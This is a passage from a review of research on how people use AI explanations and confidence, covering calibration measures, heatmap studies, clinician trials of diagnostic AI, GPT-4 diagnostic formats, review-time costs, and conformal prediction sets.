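A better Brier score does not by itself show better calibration. Ann and Ben are right equally often, and Ben's Brier score is worse only because he is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't show which answers to double-check. Cora is right on 90% of the answers she is 90% sure of and on 50% of the others, so her score is better than Ann's even though they are equally well calibrated. Dev's score is also better than Ann's, despite his being overconfident by 15 points, because he is right more often.

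This matters for the house-price study, in which showing people evidence for all classes led to a better Brier score than showing them a recommendation with an explanation (0.267 against 0.290). The group shown evidence for all classes was also right more often (about 61% against 54%, by the earlier calculation), so its accuracy term is about 0.238, compared with 0.248 for the other group. This difference accounts for nearly half of the 0.023 improvement in the Brier score. The rest could come from better calibration, better discrimination or both.

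The same figures suggest that neither group's confidence was very useful. If people in the recommendation group had given the same answers but always stated 54% confidence, they would have scored 0.248 instead of 0.290. The group that saw all the evidence would have scored 0.238 instead of 0.267 by always stating 61%. In both groups, the harm from poor calibration outweighed any gain from being surer of some answers than of others.

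### Confidence ratings for heatmaps and other image explanations

The studies of image explanations used rating scales instead of probabilities. In the matching study by Xie and colleagues, participants rated their confidence from 1 ("not sure") to 5 ("completely sure") as they matched heatmaps to class names. The table gives the averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| Maps | Machine learning students | First-year students |
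|---|---|---|
| One ordinary map per class | 1.60 ± 0.24 | 1.40 ± 0.11 |
| Multiplied by an inverse map (SCOUT) | 2.60 ± 0.24 | 2.80 ± 0.17 |
| Two-stage method | 3.60 ± 0.24 | 3.40 ± 0.16 |

People were most confident with the maps they matched best. But the first-year students were twice as confident with SCOUT maps as with ordinary ones, although they matched only 51% of the SCOUT maps correctly, no better than guessing. Moving from SCOUT to the two-stage maps raised their accuracy by 24 percentage points but their confidence by only 0.6. They may have felt more confident with SCOUT maps than with ordinary ones because the two SCOUT maps looked different from each other, whether or not they could tell what the difference meant.

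These ratings can't show whether people were well calibrated, because nobody knows what percentage a rating of 3.6 stands for. If 1 means a guess between two options (50%) and 5 means 100%, with equal steps between them, then 3.6 is 82.5%. The machine learning students, who matched 83% of the two-stage maps correctly, would be almost perfectly calibrated. If 1 means 0% instead, the same rating is 65%, and they would be clearly underconfident. For the first-year students with SCOUT maps, the two conversions give 72.5% and 45%, so these students were either very overconfident or slightly underconfident.

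The averages also combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether people were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Kim and colleagues' HIVE study separates cases in which the model was right from those in which it was wrong, but only for the task in which people judged a single explanation. Participants rated their confidence in the model's prediction. With Grad-CAM, the average rating was 2.9 when the model was right and 2.8 when it was wrong. The difference was also 0.1 for ProtoTree, and it was larger for BagNet (3.0 and 2.7) and ProtoPNet (3.0 and 2.4). Kim and colleagues report accuracy but not confidence for the four-option task, so their results can't show whether seeing four explanations makes people more or less sure than seeing one.

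Participants in HIVE may have overestimated how well they were doing. On a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good, they rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 on average after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores. Several wrote that they had done worse than they expected, and nobody wrote that they had done better.

Of the three, only the 2026 pilot by Tomczyk and colleagues reports confidence separately for right and wrong answers when people chose among four explanations. Participants rated their confidence from 1 ("not confident at all") to 4 ("completely confident"). The last column shows the average over all answers, calculated from the reported figures.

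| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 2.95 | 2.32 | +0.63 | 2.59 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.70 | 2.34 | +0.36 | 2.49 |
| ProtoViT | 2.51 | 2.42 | +0.09 | 2.46 |
| PDiscoFormer | 2.40 | 2.54 | −0.14 | 2.50 |

With IsoPartFormer, people were noticeably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while with PDiscoFormer they were slightly more confident in the wrong ones. Tomczyk and colleagues didn't test these differences statistically. The paper reports a significant result (p = 0.02) in a sentence that seems to be about confidence, but that test compared accuracy. If individual ratings varied by about one point, which is plausible on a four-point scale, the difference for IsoPartFormer would be about three times its standard error, and the one for PDiscoFormer would be well within the range expected by chance.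 This rough estimate treats all 99 answers per method as independent, although each person gave three of them.

Pooling answers in this way also mixes differences between people with each person's ability to judge their own answers. If more confident people are also better at the task, right answers will get higher confidence ratings overall, even if no individual can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. Separating the two would take many more than three answers per person.

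Average confidence, shown in the last column, was almost the same for all four methods, although accuracy ranged from 43% with IsoPartFormer to chance level with PDiscoFormer. In the matching study, by contrast, confidence varied greatly with the kind of map. One likely reason is that participants there had practised and checked their guesses against the answers, so they had some idea of how well they could read the maps. If so, feedback may improve calibration as much as the choice of display does.

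The method that does best on people's reported confidence can also differ depending on whether they see one explanation or four. When pilot participants judged one prediction at a time with Grad-CAM, a randomly chosen correct prediction would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 65% of the time, counting ties as half. This compares with 57% for IsoPartFormer, 53% for each of the other two methods, and 50% for guessing.

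A calibration curve would show much more than these averages. It groups answers by stated confidence and plots the share that are right in each group, so overconfidence appears as points below the diagonal. None of these three studies collected the probabilities needed to draw one. The house-price study did, and its roughly 1,200 answers per display would be enough for a separate curve for each display. But Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, so anyone who trusted it as much as its usual accuracy justified would look overconfident.

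## Studies with clinicians weighing several diagnoses

Doctors routinely choose from a list of possible diagnoses, which they call a differential diagnosis. Most participants in the studies described so far had no comparable training. Someone who knows nothing about birds can't judge whether a highlighted wing is good evidence for a species, but a radiologist should notice when a map for pneumonia highlights a collarbone. Clinicians might therefore benefit more than lay people from explanations for several classes.

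It is hard to tell how clinicians interpret explanations for several diagnoses, because medical studies differ in what they show for the alternatives. Some give only names, some add probabilities, and a few offer heatmaps, similar cases or written reasons. Names and probabilities show a doctor which other diagnoses were possible and how likely the model rated each one, but they don't explain why.

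### Predictions without explanations

Clinicians can gain a great deal from predictions alone. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 clinicians to diagnose 100 endoscopic images of ears, first alone and then, three months later, with a model's answers. The model gave a primary label (chronic otitis media, fluid in the middle ear, or neither) and indicated whether each of four other conditions, such as a fungal infection, was present. A patient can have one of those conditions as well as the primary disease, so these secondary labels weren't lower-ranked alternatives to the primary label. The clinicians saw no probabilities or heatmaps.

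| Group | Primary diagnosis right, alone | Right with AI | Accepted the AI's answer when their first answer differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 otology professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% |

The model alone was right 95% of the time, so every group would have done better by copying it. The professors overrode it most often and ended up less accurate than the senior residents. No group did the second session without AI, so part of the residents' improvement may be due to three more months of training.

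Yi and colleagues used only images on which two specialists had agreed completely, which removed the ambiguous cases where a second candidate would matter most. The model was also wrong about only five primary diagnoses, too few to measure harm reliably. But the size of the gains shows why a test of explanations needs a group that sees only the prediction, because otherwise the benefit of the prediction can be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation.

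### What one heatmap adds

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of them with heatmaps or other attributions. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured effects on diagnostic decisions, 23 reported an improvement, but the comparison was sometimes with a prediction alone and sometimes with no AI at all. About two thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians.

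The more rigorous studies in the review are less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with a prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. About 31% of the changes of mind that the heatmaps prompted were wrong. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In another study, 45 emergency physicians who saw predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work didn't change their diagnoses.

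Medical training doesn't seem to protect people from bad AI advice. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on the AI. Researchers designed the heatmaps by hand, so a poor explanation method can't be the whole reason. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to heatmaps when the AI's advice was unsafe.

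Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students with a much weaker model, which was right about 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Participants judged whether an image showed an abnormality, then reconsidered after seeing a heatmap. Later they also saw the model's yes-or-no answer and its confidence. The feedback improved accuracy except when the model was wrong. It also didn't improve students' accuracy when there was an abnormality.

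Explanations tend to make clinicians more confident. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found that dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained how it distinguished melanomas from moles. But in one of the studies in the review, which had six clinicians, explanations increased confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

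### Heatmaps for up to three diagnoses

Of these studies, an experiment on respiratory failure came closest to showing heatmaps for several classes. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

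According to *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registration, clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three diagnoses for six patients. In one group, every score above 50 also came with a Grad-CAM heatmap, so a patient could have anywhere from zero to three heatmaps. Diagnoses that scored 50 or below had no heatmap, so clinicians couldn't examine the evidence for them. Miller's proposal would require evidence for those diagnoses too.

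According to The Hospitalist, the group with heatmaps had 226 clinicians and the group without had 231. Clinicians working alone were about 73% accurate. With a reasonably accurate model, their accuracy rose 2.9 percentage points when they saw only scores and 4.4 points when they also saw heatmaps.

For three of the six patients, the researchers deliberately biased one of the scores. One biased model gave pneumonia a high score whenever the patient was 80 or older, and another gave heart failure a high score whenever the patient's body mass index was at least 30. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with the biased models, and the heatmaps didn't prevent the decline. For one patient without pneumonia, the heatmap highlighted bones instead of lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, even though, unlike participants in the bird studies, they had the knowledge to recognise bad evidence.

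No known experiment has compared showing clinicians one heatmap with showing them a heatmap for every candidate diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues compared heatmaps with no heatmaps, so their results can't show whether a second or third map helped. Testing this would require two more groups, one shown a heatmap for only the highest-scoring diagnosis and the other shown heatmaps for all three.

### Probabilities and similar images for seven skin diagnoses

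There is better evidence on showing probabilities for every class. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and Rinner tested 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them qualified dermatologists. Participants assigned photographs of skin lesions to one of seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one of several kinds of support. When they saw a neural network's probabilities for all seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing only the probability that the lesion was malignant didn't help, which makes sense because that number doesn't distinguish one malignant disease from another.

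It is unclear how much the probabilities for the other six diagnoses contributed, because nobody saw only the highest probability. Each batch contained equal numbers of all seven diagnoses, and the network's average accuracy across the diagnoses was 77.7%. People who always chose the network's top answer would therefore have done about as well as those who considered all the probabilities.

The lower-ranked probabilities seemed to influence behaviour. When people changed their diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the network's top answer, and they were more likely to switch if the network gave that answer a much higher probability than their own. Those who stuck with a different diagnosis had usually chosen one that the network ranked second or third. Seeing their own answer in second place may have encouraged them to keep it, but people may also have better reasons to disagree with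 the network when the runner-up is plausible.

The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, while experts changed 14.7%. Experts who were unsure of their first answer gained 13 percentage points from the probabilities, but confident experts gained nothing.

Tschandl and Rinner then altered some of the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. Among 155 participants, the median change was a gain of 9.5 points with the real probabilities and a loss of 6.3 points with the altered ones, and even experts were affected. This is a harsh test of a multi-class display. When a network makes a genuine mistake, the right answer often comes a close second, as screwdriver did in the misclassified photograph. A random swap is more likely to leave the right diagnosis with a very low probability, and then users can't tell from the runner-up that the first diagnosis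 may be wrong.

Another group saw something closer to an explanation for every class. The system displayed the four most similar images from a database for each of the seven diagnoses, 28 in total. Accuracy didn't improve, and participants enlarged fewer images over time.

Similar cases can help in other settings. In *AI co-pilot*, radiology residents used a search for similar patients when reading CT scans of rare lung diseases, and their accuracy doubled from 0.17 to 0.34. The residents knew little about these diseases, so they had more to learn from examples. How the examples are selected may also matter, because an ordinary search can return more examples of the more likely disease, while showing four images for every diagnosis gives no hint about which one fits best.

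Tschandl and Rinner used heatmaps to find something worth teaching, rather than showing them to participants as support. They compared Grad-CAM maps across diagnoses and noticed that the maps highlighted the surrounding skin more when the network predicted actinic keratosis, a condition caused by sun damage. They then taught 189 medical students to look for sun damage around the lesion. The students' accuracy on pigmented actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and their overall accuracy from 55.2% to 59.1%. The study had no untaught comparison group, so practice may have contributed. Still, comparing maps for several classes may be more useful to someone studying many cases than to a doctor with one patient.

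### Five diagnoses from a language model

Language models can give written reasons for each candidate diagnosis, which seems better suited to medicine than a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from a language model with 101 US radiologists. Each read 20 short case descriptions with scans and typed a diagnosis. One group had no AI support. The others saw output from GPT-4, a model from 2023, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses in order of likelihood, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

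| Format | AI's first answer right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI's first answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The ranges in the last column separate cases by whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

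The paper describes the list inconsistently. According to the results section, it included a short justification for each diagnosis, but according to the discussion, it gave no explicit reasons, unlike the step-by-step reasoning. The lists averaged 209 words for five diagnoses, or about 42 words each, so the radiologists probably saw a sentence or two about each diagnosis.

These results seem to contradict the house-price study by Le and colleagues, in which lay people relied less on a wrong model when they saw evidence for every class. But those participants got no recommendation, whereas the first entry in a list ordered by likelihood is still a recommendation. In the seven cases where that entry was wrong, most radiologists still gave it as their answer, even though the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of those cases.

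Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. That could explain mistakes in the four cases where the right diagnosis wasn't on the list, but not why people would prefer a wrong first entry to a right one below it.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 9.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a list, but part of that gap may come from how often GPT-4 was right rather than from how people read the two formats. GPT-4's first answer was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 13 when it produced a list. Radiologists in the step-by-step group followed right advice more than 90% of the time and rejected wrong advice 70% of the time. If GPT-4 had been wrong in three more of their cases, their accuracy would have fallen by between 3 and 14 points, depending on how often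 they found the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for differences in GPT-4's accuracy between formats in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no advantage when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. On those cases, radiologists scored 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. These percentages fit a set of eight cases, and they are so high that GPT-4 was almost certainly right in every case.

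The list therefore worked well when its first entry was right and less well when it was wrong, which is when the alternatives should have helped. This conclusion is uncertain because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and some may have been harder to spot. Spitzer and colleagues think lists may suit more accurate models, since doctors would see fewer wrong first entries. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful.

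### Competing cases and arguments

Two small studies from an Italian group had better results with designs that either leave the diagnoses unranked or present the case against them. Fregosi (2025) calls the usual approach, in which a system presents one recommendation to persuade, "oracular". The alternative is a "judicial" system, in which the clinician weighs competing arguments.

*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) replaced advice with examples, giving one explanation for each possible outcome. Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% among 16 clinicians, with specialists benefiting most. The examples resemble the similar images in the skin study, which had no effect. But the average gain was only about two percentage points, so the two results may not differ much.

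In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested contrasting explanations, which gave evidence for and against a diagnosis. Experienced users became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), and confidence also rose. Overall accuracy reportedly rose by 0.24, which would be a very large increase if it means 24 percentage points. Only ten clinicians took part, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

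Less experienced users benefited less, possibly because they found it harder to process the competing arguments. In the ear and skin studies, by contrast, less experienced people gained the most. A novice can improve by copying an accurate prediction, but weighing arguments for several diagnoses takes medical knowledge. If larger studies find the same difference, explanations for several diagnoses would be most useful to specialists with difficult cases, and trainees might do better with a prediction alone, as long as the model is reliable.

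Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. The two studies above were the only ones with positive results, and they had 26 participants in total if nobody took part in both.

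## What reviewing several explanations costs, and how to limit the number

Each explanation takes time to read, and a display for ten classes can contain ten times as much material as a display for one. The most detailed timings come from Kornowicz's income study. After the last of the four cases, participants also used the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, to rate how demanding the task had been.

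| Group | Seconds per case | Workload (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 41.2 | 0.275 |
| No assistance | 41.3 | 0.264 |
| Evidence on demand, no recommendation | 51.7 | 0.280 |
| All evidence shown, no recommendation | 56.4 | 0.292 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 57.2 | 0.270 |

All three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the two without it, by 10 to 16 seconds per case. An extra 15 seconds per case would add 25 minutes to a set of 100 cases, which would take 69 minutes with a recommendation alone. The extra time did not measurably improve people's estimates in this study.

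The workload ratings didn't differ significantly. Kornowicz suggests that the extra time was too short, and four cases too few, for people to notice the effort. Someone working through 100 cases might notice it, so the result only weakly supports the idea that reading evidence takes no effort.

In the house-price study by Le and colleagues, reviewing more classes didn't measurably slow people down. Participants took 17.9 minutes with a recommendation and one chart, 18.6 minutes with one unlabelled chart, and 18.1 minutes with charts for all three price bands. The first and last times differ by 10 seconds over 12 houses. But individual times varied so much that the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 12 seconds less to 14 seconds more per house with all three charts. The study therefore can't rule out a slowdown nearly as large as the one Kornowicz found.

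The two studies also measured different things. Kornowicz's participants went from no evidence to some, while Le and colleagues' went from one chart to as many as three. A second chart in a familiar format may be quicker to read than the first, and people could skip the chart for any price band they had already ruled out.

### From two classes to ten

Kornowicz's figure of 15 seconds is the time for one explanation, because people shown two classes were in effect reading a single explanation. It therefore shouldn't be multiplied by five to estimate the time for ten classes. If ten separate explanations took 15 seconds each, 100 cases would take over four hours longer. Comparing the classes could add more time, since ten classes form 45 pairs, compared with one pair for two classes. Most people would probably stop reading well before that and leave the remaining explanations unread.

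Review time depends on the complexity of each explanation as well as the number of explanations. In the bird study by Kim and colleagues, sessions averaged 6.6 minutes for BagNet and 6.9 for Grad-CAM, which both use heatmaps, but 10.4 for ProtoTree and 13.6 for ProtoPNet, which use prototypes. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes, each with its source image, a heatmap, a similarity score and a weight, so four explanations would put 40 prototypes on the screen. Kim and colleagues showed participants little more than the matches between prototypes and parts of the bird, but ProtoPNet sessions still took the longest, partly because participants also had to rate how similar each match was.

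These averages combine sessions with one explanation at a time and sessions with four, so they don't show how much time the additional three added. They may have added little, because the four-option study with Grad-CAM cost $70 for 50 people paid $12 an hour. That works out at seven minutes each, almost exactly the average for all Grad-CAM sessions. However, the payment may have been based on expected rather than actual time.

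### Whether people find a second explanation useful

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people how useful they found explanations. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered four-option logic questions from a law school admission test. All assisted groups saw an AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, and others saw explanations of the top two answers.

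Fewer people called the explanations useful than called the AI's help useful overall, and especially few did so when the AI explained two answers. Bansal and colleagues didn't test these differences statistically. On the logic questions, 66% of people who saw two explanations found the AI's help useful overall, compared with 45% of those who saw only a recommendation and its confidence. People may find a second explanation more worthwhile when a question has four possible answers than when the only alternative to "positive" is "negative".

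Explanations can also save time. The explanations for the reviews were highlighted words or sentences, and about 30% of the people who mentioned using them said the highlights helped them read faster. Bansal and colleagues didn't report whether the highlights made people faster. Readers save time by skipping text, which is risky if the highlights support only one answer. One book review began with praise and ended negatively, and someone who saw only the praise highlighted could easily have stopped there. Highlighting the best evidence for each answer would still let people skim, with less risk of missing opposing evidence.

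### Time and workload for professionals

Results from lay participants may not apply to experts, and it isn't obvious in which direction they would be wrong. An expert can see at once what a highlighted feature means, but also knows enough to question it.

Both tendencies appear in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, a 2026 study of doctors in nephrology and obstetrics who used an AI tool with interactive explanations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average workload rating of seven junior clinicians was 51.5 without the tool and 45.7 with it. The ratings of nine senior clinicians fell by a similar amount, from 44.4 to 38.4, but this drop was not statistically significant. The juniors used the tool to structure and speed up their analysis. The seniors spent extra time checking it, and one chief physician studied its "cluttered" charts at length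 to compare the system's logic with her own.

The workload probably fell because the tool gathered patient data that clinicians would otherwise have had to collect themselves. A display that only adds heatmaps to an X-ray saves no such work. The study compared the tool with no tool, so it doesn't show how much explanations of further diagnoses would add to the workload. No known study has measured that for clinicians. The nearest evidence comes from the skin cancer study, in which people enlarged fewer of the similar images as the session went on.

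### When an explanation is worth reading

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that skipping explanations is often a sensible choice. People can follow the AI with almost no effort, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the AI's answer. They tend to check only if it takes much less effort than doing the task alone and being right matters enough. Earlier studies may have found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance because checking the explanation was about as much work as the task itself.

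To test this, they asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments. Its explanation was the path it had supposedly taken, and whenever its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The experiments varied the effort and the reward separately:

- **Difficulty of the maze.** A highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in small or medium ones, which people could solve more easily by themselves.
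- **Difficulty of the explanation.** When the path was written out as "left, up, right" and so on, people over-relied more than with a highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.
- **Visibility of the mistake.** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.
- **Reward.** People over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

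A rough calculation shows why the size of the bonus matters. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and checking its path always leads to the correct exit. Each check then raises the chance of a bonus by 20 percentage points, which is worth 10 cents if the bonus is 50 cents and 0.2 cents if it is one cent. At the participants' basic pay of $12 an hour, the larger bonus justifies 30 seconds of checking and the smaller one about half a second.

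If a model's probabilities are accurate, the chance that explaining an additional class will correct a mistake is at most that class's probability. GoogleNet classified the photograph of the screwdriver correctly but gave syringe a probability of 38%. At 15 seconds per explanation, reading explanations of classes with that probability would take at least about 40 seconds for each mistake corrected, and at least 25 minutes for classes with a probability of 1%.

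Vasconcelos and colleagues tested explanations of only one answer. Their maze explanations were also easier to check than heatmaps, because a path through a wall proves a mistake. A heatmap that covers the shaft of a screwdriver doesn't show whether the label is right. If a second label's heatmap looks almost the same, the user has reviewed twice as much and still can't tell which label is right.

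### A fixed number, or a share of the probability

Because each further class is less likely to be right, designers need a rule for how many to explain. The simplest is to explain a fixed number, such as the top two or three. This keeps the layout and reading time predictable, but it adds unnecessary explanations when the model's confidence in its top class is high. It can also leave out the right class when that confidence is low.

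An alternative is to explain the runner-up only when the model is unsure. Bansal and colleagues added a second explanation whenever the AI's confidence was below its median, which was about 89% for both kinds of review. This halved the number of second explanations people had to read, and they still saw one for seven of the AI's eight mistakes. However, their answers weren't significantly more accurate than when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

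A display could also add classes, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to at least 95%. For the photograph of a cello and a guitar, cello (0.839), acoustic guitar (0.081) and banjo (0.036) total 0.956, so the display would explain those three and leave out violin, the next class and the main alternative to cello.

For the screwdriver, the top two classes have a combined probability of only 0.87, so reaching 0.95 requires another 0.08 from classes that share the remaining 0.13. One more class might be enough, but if GoogleNet's other 998 classes shared the 0.13 equally, it would take more than 600. The rule also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. Neural networks are often overconfident, so classes that supposedly cover 95% of the probability may contain the right answer much less than 95% of the time.

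### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction corrects for this by checking the model against cases with known answers. It produces a set of classes for each new case and lets the designer choose how often the set may miss the correct class. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard construction.

The designer first chooses an error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.05, and collects $n$ cases that the model wasn't trained on. For each of these, the method calculates how badly the model did on the correct class $y_i$:

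$$s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

It then sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. For a new case $x$, the set contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

With 99 cases and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.93, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.07. For the photograph with the cello, the set would contain cello and acoustic guitar.

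The set is guaranteed to contain the right class with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. This is because the score of a new case's correct class is equally likely to have any rank among the scores of all $n+1$ cases. Its chance of being among the lowest $k$ is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but the new case must come from the same source as the earlier ones. The guarantee is also an average over cases, so the sets can miss a rare or difficult class much more often than 5% of the time.

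### How people use conformal sets

Cresswell and colleagues compared conformal sets with a fixed number of labels. In their main experiment, 450 people identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. They had no help, three suggested labels, or a conformal set that contained the right answer about as often as the three labels did. The conformal sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels. People were significantly more accurate with them than with three labels in all three tasks, but clearly faster only in the task with names.

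Most of the benefit came from sets with a single label, which are in effect recommendations. The group shown three labels saw no probabilities or ranking, so they didn't know which label the model ranked first. The experiment therefore doesn't show that conformal sets are better than a ranked list.

A larger study that did rank the labels had less favourable results. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, had 600 people choose among 1,000 labels for each photograph. Some saw the model's top label or its top ten, with probabilities, and others saw a conformal set sorted by confidence. People were less accurate with conformal sets than with the top labels on ordinary photographs, but the sets helped on photographs distorted with effects such as blur or snow.

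Among 25,000 ordinary photographs, 56% had a conformal set with at most one label, but 17% had a set with more than 15. For the hardest distorted photographs, the conformal sets included the right answer for nine images out of ten, compared with two out of ten for the top ten labels, but those sets averaged 91 labels. People can scan 91 names, though not comfortably, but reading 91 explanations at 15 seconds each would take about 23 minutes for one photograph.

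How much a large set matters depends on what the user knows. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, a 2025 paper, simulates two extreme kinds of user. An expert who can verify every label is right whenever the set contains the right answer, however large the set is. Someone who picks at random from a set of ten is right a tenth as often as the expert. The simulation leaves out the time real experts need to verify each label.

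Designers can also make users choose from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) with 2,751 people who labelled photographs. Those who had to pick a label from the set were more accurate than those who were free to ignore it. Smaller sets make the choice easier but leave out the right answer more often, so the researchers searched for the error rate at which people did best instead of fixing it at 5%. However, users who must choose from the set cannot answer correctly when it omits the right answer. They also lose the control over options that Miller considers essential.

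All three experiments showed people labels, not explanations. Even for labels, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers lack a deep understanding of how people use the sets. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) describes ConformaSight, one of the methods for explaining a conformal set. ConformaSight shows how the calibration process influenced the set, which is different from showing the evidence for each class in it.

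### Letting the user choose, or anticipating a mistake

Users can also choose which classes to examine, as Miller proposes. In Kornowicz's on-demand group, 57 of 91 people (62.6%) opened the evidence both for and against a high income in all four cases. Most people opened the two lists within a few seconds of each other, so they seem to have wanted to reveal everything rather than investigate one possibility at a time. With ten classes, they would have had more reason to be selective. But users won't ask for the evidence for a class they haven't thought of, such as violin.

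Buçinca and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their system predicts which wrong answer a person is likely to give, such as violin for the cello, and explains why its own answer is better. The person needs only one comparison, which addresses a mistake they might really make. However, the system needs some way to predict people's mistakes, for example from the answers of earlier users.

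The table applies each rule to that photograph. The conformal set uses the invented cut-off of 0.07.

| Rule | Classes explained | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| Top two | Cello, acoustic guitar | Explanations (Bansal and colleagues) |
| Top four | Cello, acoustic guitar, banjo, violin | Explanations without class names (Kim and colleagues) |
| Every class that scores above 50% | Cello | Heatmaps (the respiratory failure study) |
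| Runner-up only if confidence is below 89% | Cello, acoustic guitar | Explanations (Bansal and colleagues) |
| 95% of the probability | Cello, acoustic guitar, banjo | None known |
| Conformal set | Cello, acoustic guitar | Labels only (Cresswell and colleagues, among others) |
| Classes the user asks for | Depends on the user | Explanations (Le and colleagues; Kornowicz) |
| The user's likely mistake | Probably cello against violin | Explanations (Buçinca and colleagues) |

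Most of the rules based on probability leave out violin. Xie and colleagues compute their heatmaps using groups of easily confused classes, and cello and violin are in the same group. Explaining only the classes in the predicted class's group could solve the problem, though nobody seems to have tested this way of choosing what to show.

Leaving classes out can also mislead people. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure, and the researchers withheld the AI's predictions for any of three diagnoses where they knew the AI was wrong. This reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians missed more diagnoses that were present. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, and users could read a missing explanation the same way. As a compromise,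 Bansal and colleagues suggest showing a short summary of the evidence for each of the top few classes and letting users open the details of those they want to investigate, which might avoid this problem.
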